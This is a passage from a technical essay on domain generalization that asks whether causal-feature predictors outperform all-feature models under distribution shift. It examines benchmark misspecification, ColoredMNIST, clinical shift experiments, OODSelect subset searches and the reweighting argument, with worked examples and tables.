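This argument works if the proportions change only according to people's features, but it can fail if they also change according to the outcome itself. If people without the outcome become twice as common relative to people with it, and nothing else changes, the odds for people with a 60% risk fall from 1.5 to 0.75 and their risk falls to 43%. The better prediction for this group is now that they do not have the outcome, so the all-feature model, which still predicts that they do, would be wrong more often than right. A model using only the causes would have no protection against this change either.

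## Whether the benchmarks contain shifts that could favour causal features

A causal-feature predictor can outperform an all-feature model in a new domain only if the relation between the target and some feature outside its parent list changes by more than the break-even amount. Most popular benchmarks probably lack such a change, and the published accuracies for the tabular ones are not enough to tell whether it occurred. The all-feature model's better results may therefore be due as much to the choice of benchmark as to the quality of the graph.

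### Four explanations for an all-feature win

An all-feature model can predict better because the graph is wrong, some parents are unmeasured, the shift is weak, or the target's equation has changed. A modeller with plenty of labelled data from the new domain can partly distinguish these explanations by refitting both models there and comparing them with the versions carried over from the training domain. The table gives the squared errors for the baseline linear model with five parents and one child. In every row, the carried-over all-feature model has a lower error than the carried-over parent-only model.

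| What happened | Parent-only, carried over | Parent-only, refitted | All-feature, carried over | All-feature, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak shift: the child gains noise of variance 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| The graph omits two parents; the child gains noise of variance 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| One parent is unmeasured and its mean rises by 2; same noise in the child | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.68 | 0.95 |
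| The target's equation gains an offset of 1; same noise in the child | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.80 |

When the shift is weak, refitting the all-feature model barely helps. When the graph omits parents whose distribution stays the same, refitting the parent-only model doesn't help, but adding the two omitted parents lowers its error to 1.00, below the all-feature model's 1.25. An unmeasured parent and a changed equation produce the same pattern, because the target changes for a reason that no measured feature explains. Only measuring the suspected cause in both domains would distinguish them.

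Existing results distinguish between the explanations only in some cases. In the 16 tasks, missing edges probably explain most of the poor results from using only the clear causes. The longer list often predicted nearly as well as the full set, which could mean either that the shift was weak or that the list already contained the unstable features.

Gardner and colleagues chose tasks on which well-tuned models lose accuracy in the new domain. Such a loss doesn't rule out a weak shift, because accuracy can also fall when the outcome becomes more common. In the diabetes task, predicting "no diabetes" for everyone is right for about 87.5% of people in the training domain and about 82.5% in the new one. This rule uses no features and loses five points, while the better of the two tree methods lost 4.5. The tree method's loss is therefore not evidence that blood pressure, or any other effect of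 diabetes, became misleading.

### What a benchmark needs in order to test causal features

A *spurious correlation* is a relation that improves predictions in the training domain but harms them elsewhere. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most leading benchmarks, though meant to test robustness to these correlations, do not shift them in a harmful way. It calls such benchmarks misspecified and derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features. A similar condition in an earlier paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, requires the non-causal correlations to reverse in the new domain or their signal-to-noise ratio to fall far enough.

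A small example (a simplification, not the theorem itself) shows how far is enough. Let the target Y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let there be two features:

C = Y + noise of variance 1

S = aY + noise of variance s²

The relation between C and the target is stable, while a and s can change between domains. In training both equal 1, and the best classifier predicts the sign of C + S. Its accuracy in any domain is Φ((1 + a)/√(1 + s²)), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. A classifier that uses C alone has accuracy Φ(1), or 84%. Leaving out S therefore gives better predictions exactly when

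(1 + a)/√(1 + s²) < 1.

If the noise stays the same, this requires *a* to be below about 0.41. If *a* stays at 1, it requires a noise variance above 3. The correlation has to weaken substantially, but it doesn't have to reverse.

The same example shows why Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues distrust benchmarks with *accuracy on the line*, a strong positive correlation, across many models, between accuracy in the training domain and accuracy in the new one. Here are three classifiers that rely on S to different degrees, with s = 1 throughout:

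| Value of a in the new domain | C alone | C + ½S | C + S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as training) | 84% | 91% | 92% |
| 0.41 | 84% | 86% | 84% |
| 0 | 84% | 81% | 76% |
| −1 | 84% | 67% | 50% |

If the new domain resembles the training domain, classifiers that rely more on S are more accurate in both. If the link has vanished or reversed, those classifiers are still more accurate in the training domain but less accurate in the new one. So if higher training accuracy reliably brings higher new-domain accuracy on a benchmark, the benchmark probably contains no shift that breaks or reverses a link like that of S.

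Accuracy in the training domain can correlate strongly with accuracy in a new one even when the shift favours causal features, because real models also differ in how well they were trained. Suppose a poorly trained parent-only model scores 70% in the training domain and 68% in the new one, while a well-trained one scores 80% and 78%. The poorly trained all-feature model scores 75% and 66%, and the well-trained one scores 85% and 76%. Leaving out the unstable features gains two points in the new domain at either level of training, yet the correlation between the two accuracies across the four models is 0.79. Comparing feature sets directly, as Nastl and Hardt do, avoids this problem, but it still cannot reveal an advantage if the unstable features never shift.

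### Which datasets pass

ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, contains a shift that could favour causal features. The digits are coloured so that colour goes with the label in the training domains and against it in the test domain. In a version from *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), an ordinary classifier trained on 500 images was right 69% of the time in the new domain, while one given no colour information was right 82% of the time. With 2,000 images, the gap narrowed to 3 points, at 90% and 93%.

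The training domains also matter. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a domain to ColoredMNIST. When colour in the added domain was correlated with the label in the same direction as in the hardest domain, accuracy in the hardest domain came close to the median. When the correlation matched the other two domains instead, accuracy in the hardest domain stayed far below the median. A reversal already present in the training data is therefore a poor test, because an ordinary model can learn from it not to rely on the feature.

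Few good tests exist beyond such constructed data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* also describes the spurious signals in CelebA (faces) and Waterbirds (birds on land or water backgrounds) as strongly shifting, and the shifts in DomainBed, a widely used suite of image benchmarks, as subtler. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that Salaudeen and his co-authors found most of the image datasets they examined in DomainBed and another suite, WILDS, to be misspecified, but did find spurious correlations in Civil Comments, a collection of online comments.

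None of these datasets is tabular. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, and the census test by Mazaheri and colleagues fits that advice. Dropping the two features that the pandemic had disturbed gained only 0.4 percentage points, but the test used real tabular data with a naturally occurring shift.

### Clinical data with shifts of known strength

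*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) found that whether methods designed for new domains help depends on how strong the shift is. It compared seven such methods with ordinary training. One task was to predict deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of records for 30,680 intensive-care patients. The models trained on data from three regions of the United States and were tested on a fourth, the South.

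To check whether the South differed from the other regions, Zhang and colleagues also trained models on its data. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived, so 0.5 is chance. The ordinary model trained on the other regions scored 0.879, a model trained only on the South 0.852, and one trained on all regions 0.878. The model trained without Southern data did at least as well in the South as the models trained with it, so the unmodified task could not be used to test whether any method handles a shift.

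They then created a shift by adding an artificial feature, a copy of the outcome with some entries flipped. In the South the copy was right only 10% of the time. In the training regions, its average accuracy varied between experiments:

| Copy correct in training | Ordinary model | Best of the seven methods | Ordinary model without the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.879 |
| 70% | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.879 |
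| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.879 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the special methods gain significantly only when the spurious correlation is extreme. The last column matters more for a causal graph, because the copy is an effect of the target and a correct graph would exclude it. Even at 70%, excluding it helped far more than any of the methods, whose search for stable relations mostly failed to solve the problem. However, the reversal in the South is far harsher than most natural shifts, and the experiment contains no other graph errors.

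A weak shift doesn't fully explain the study's results. On chest X-rays from a hospital outside the United States, an ordinary model scored 0.862 across eight diagnoses, while a model trained at that hospital scored 0.894. The domains did differ, yet none of the seven methods consistently beat ordinary training.

### Failures hidden in an average

Accuracy on the line can hold for a new domain as a whole and fail for a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such parts with a method called OODSelect:

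1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training domain and measure each one's accuracy on held-out cases there.
2. Record which cases in the new domain each model gets right.
3. Give every new-domain case a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between training-domain accuracy and accuracy on the weighted cases as negative as possible, with a penalty that holds the subset to a chosen size.
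4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

The table lists the largest subset in each dataset whose correlation was below −0.3:

| Dataset | Cases in the new domain | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Civil Comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
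| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (sketches of objects) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole new domain and −0.60 in the subset of 55,000. The better models therefore tended to do worse on more than three-quarters of the images. Overall accuracy still rose across the better models, so their accuracy on the other 16,433 images must have risen more than three times as fast as it fell on the subset.

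The controls are fairly convincing evidence that this flexible search did not just find patterns in noise. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most often misclassified cases had a correlation near zero, so the method does more than collect hard cases. The correlation stayed negative, though its strength changed, when the selection and the final check used different families of neural network.

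It is less clear that spurious features are the cause. Suppose the new hospital labels borderline X-rays as abnormal and the training hospitals label them as normal. The better a model has learned the training hospitals' standard, the more often it will be wrong on those images. Labelling errors have the same effect in a two-class task. A model that predicts the true label 90% of the time agrees with only 10% of flipped labels, while a model that predicts it 70% of the time agrees with 30%. A model that used only causal features would still have both problems.

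Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues studied images and text, and they did not compare causal features with all features. A similar search on Nastl and Hardt's tabular datasets could show whether causal features predict better for some groups of people, even though the all-feature model predicts better overall. This search may need little new training, because Nastl and Hardt already trained 42,000 models for their main results and another 468,000 for robustness checks.

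### The case for natural shifts

Nastl and Hardt hold that advocates of causal methods bear the burden of proof and should provide real datasets where the methods succeed. They argue that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in the kind of tables they studied, which resemble the data users face, though they do not dispute the theory itself.

This is a good answer to part of the misspecification argument. Benchmarks chosen because accuracy on the line fails there are cases where unstable features do harm. Success on them shows that a method works under such a shift, but not that such shifts are common. Someone who wants the best average accuracy in the next state or survey year, and has no particular knowledge of how it will differ, should give more weight to the 16 tasks.

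A modeller can sometimes predict the shift. Stanford HAI describes a set of lung images in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube does well on those images but could miss the condition in untreated patients. The tube is an effect of the diagnosis, so the patients who most need a diagnosis won't have a tube. Nastl and Hardt point to two similar tasks as promising: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

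### The reweighting argument

Nastl and Hardt's explanation for the all-feature model's success, that a new domain may contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, can be written as an equation. They call such domains positive reweightings of one another. Let x be a person's features and y the outcome, and suppose

p_new(x, y) = w(x) · p_old(x, y), with w(x) > 0.

The weight cancels out of the probability of the outcome given x, so the best classifier in one domain is also the best in the other. This can fail if the weight also depends on the outcome, as in the earlier example of a 60% risk.

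The argument applies to the best possible classifier, which a fitted model only approximates. A model's extra error is a sum over the kinds of people for whom its prediction differs from the best classifier's, and reweighting multiplies each term by w(x). If no weight exceeds W, the extra error in the new domain is at most W times the extra error in training. A model within half a percentage point of the best in training can therefore be up to five points worse than the best in the new domain if the people it misjudges become ten times as common. If some kinds of people were absent from training, as some skills may have been in ASSISTments, no such limit exists.

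More seriously, the assumption already implies the conclusion. If w depends only on the features, the relation between the full set of features and the target is the same in every domain, and with enough data no subset of the features can predict better. The argument explains why using all features would work best if the domains were like this, but it doesn't show that they are. *Domain Generalization* (2025) similarly attributes the strong record of ordinary training on images to benchmarks in which one classifier suits every domain.

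The assumption is easy to test with labelled data from two domains. The test pools the data, adds a column recording each person's domain, and checks whether that column improves the predictions. Under reweighting, the column adds nothing once the features are known. Nastl and Hardt's tests of single features suggest that the assumption often fails across places. Removing the state lowered accuracy for hypertension and public health coverage, so the remaining features must relate differently to the outcome in different states.

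Even so, the best classifier may hardly change, because a change in someone's risk alters the best yes-or-no prediction only if the risk crosses 50%. Large shifts may therefore not show up in the published accuracies.

### When the target's own relation changes

Shifts in the target's distribution given the features seem to be common in tabular data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), who assembled the WhyShift collection of natural tabular shifts, found that this kind of shift was the most common across five datasets. Reddy and colleagues also found that the relation between features and target differed across domains in eight datasets.

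Such findings alone do not favour causal features. When clinics start measuring blood pressure differently, the relation between the target and the full set of features changes, and a correct parent list protects against that. That relation also changes when smoking becomes more or less harmful, or when an unrecorded cause of diabetes spreads, but then the relation between the target and its measured parents changes too. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists expect such changes in causal relations. For example, smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

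In the baseline model with five parents, suppose each parent's effect on the target halves in the new domain, from 0.5 to 0.25, and both predictors keep their old coefficients. The correct parent-only model's error rises from 1 to 1.31. The all-feature model's error rises only from 0.50 to 0.58, because it also uses the child, which reflects the target's actual value. The parent-only model now predicts better only if the noise added to the child has a variance above 2.94, compared with 2 when the parents' effects don't change.

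Running the pooled test twice, once with all the features and once with only the parents, would help to separate these cases. If the domain column improves predictions from all the features but not from the parents alone, the unstable relations involve features outside the parent list, and a strong enough shift will favour that list. If the column improves both, the list omits a measured parent, a parent is unmeasured, or the target's equation has changed. Adding measured features to the list can fix only the first of these problems.
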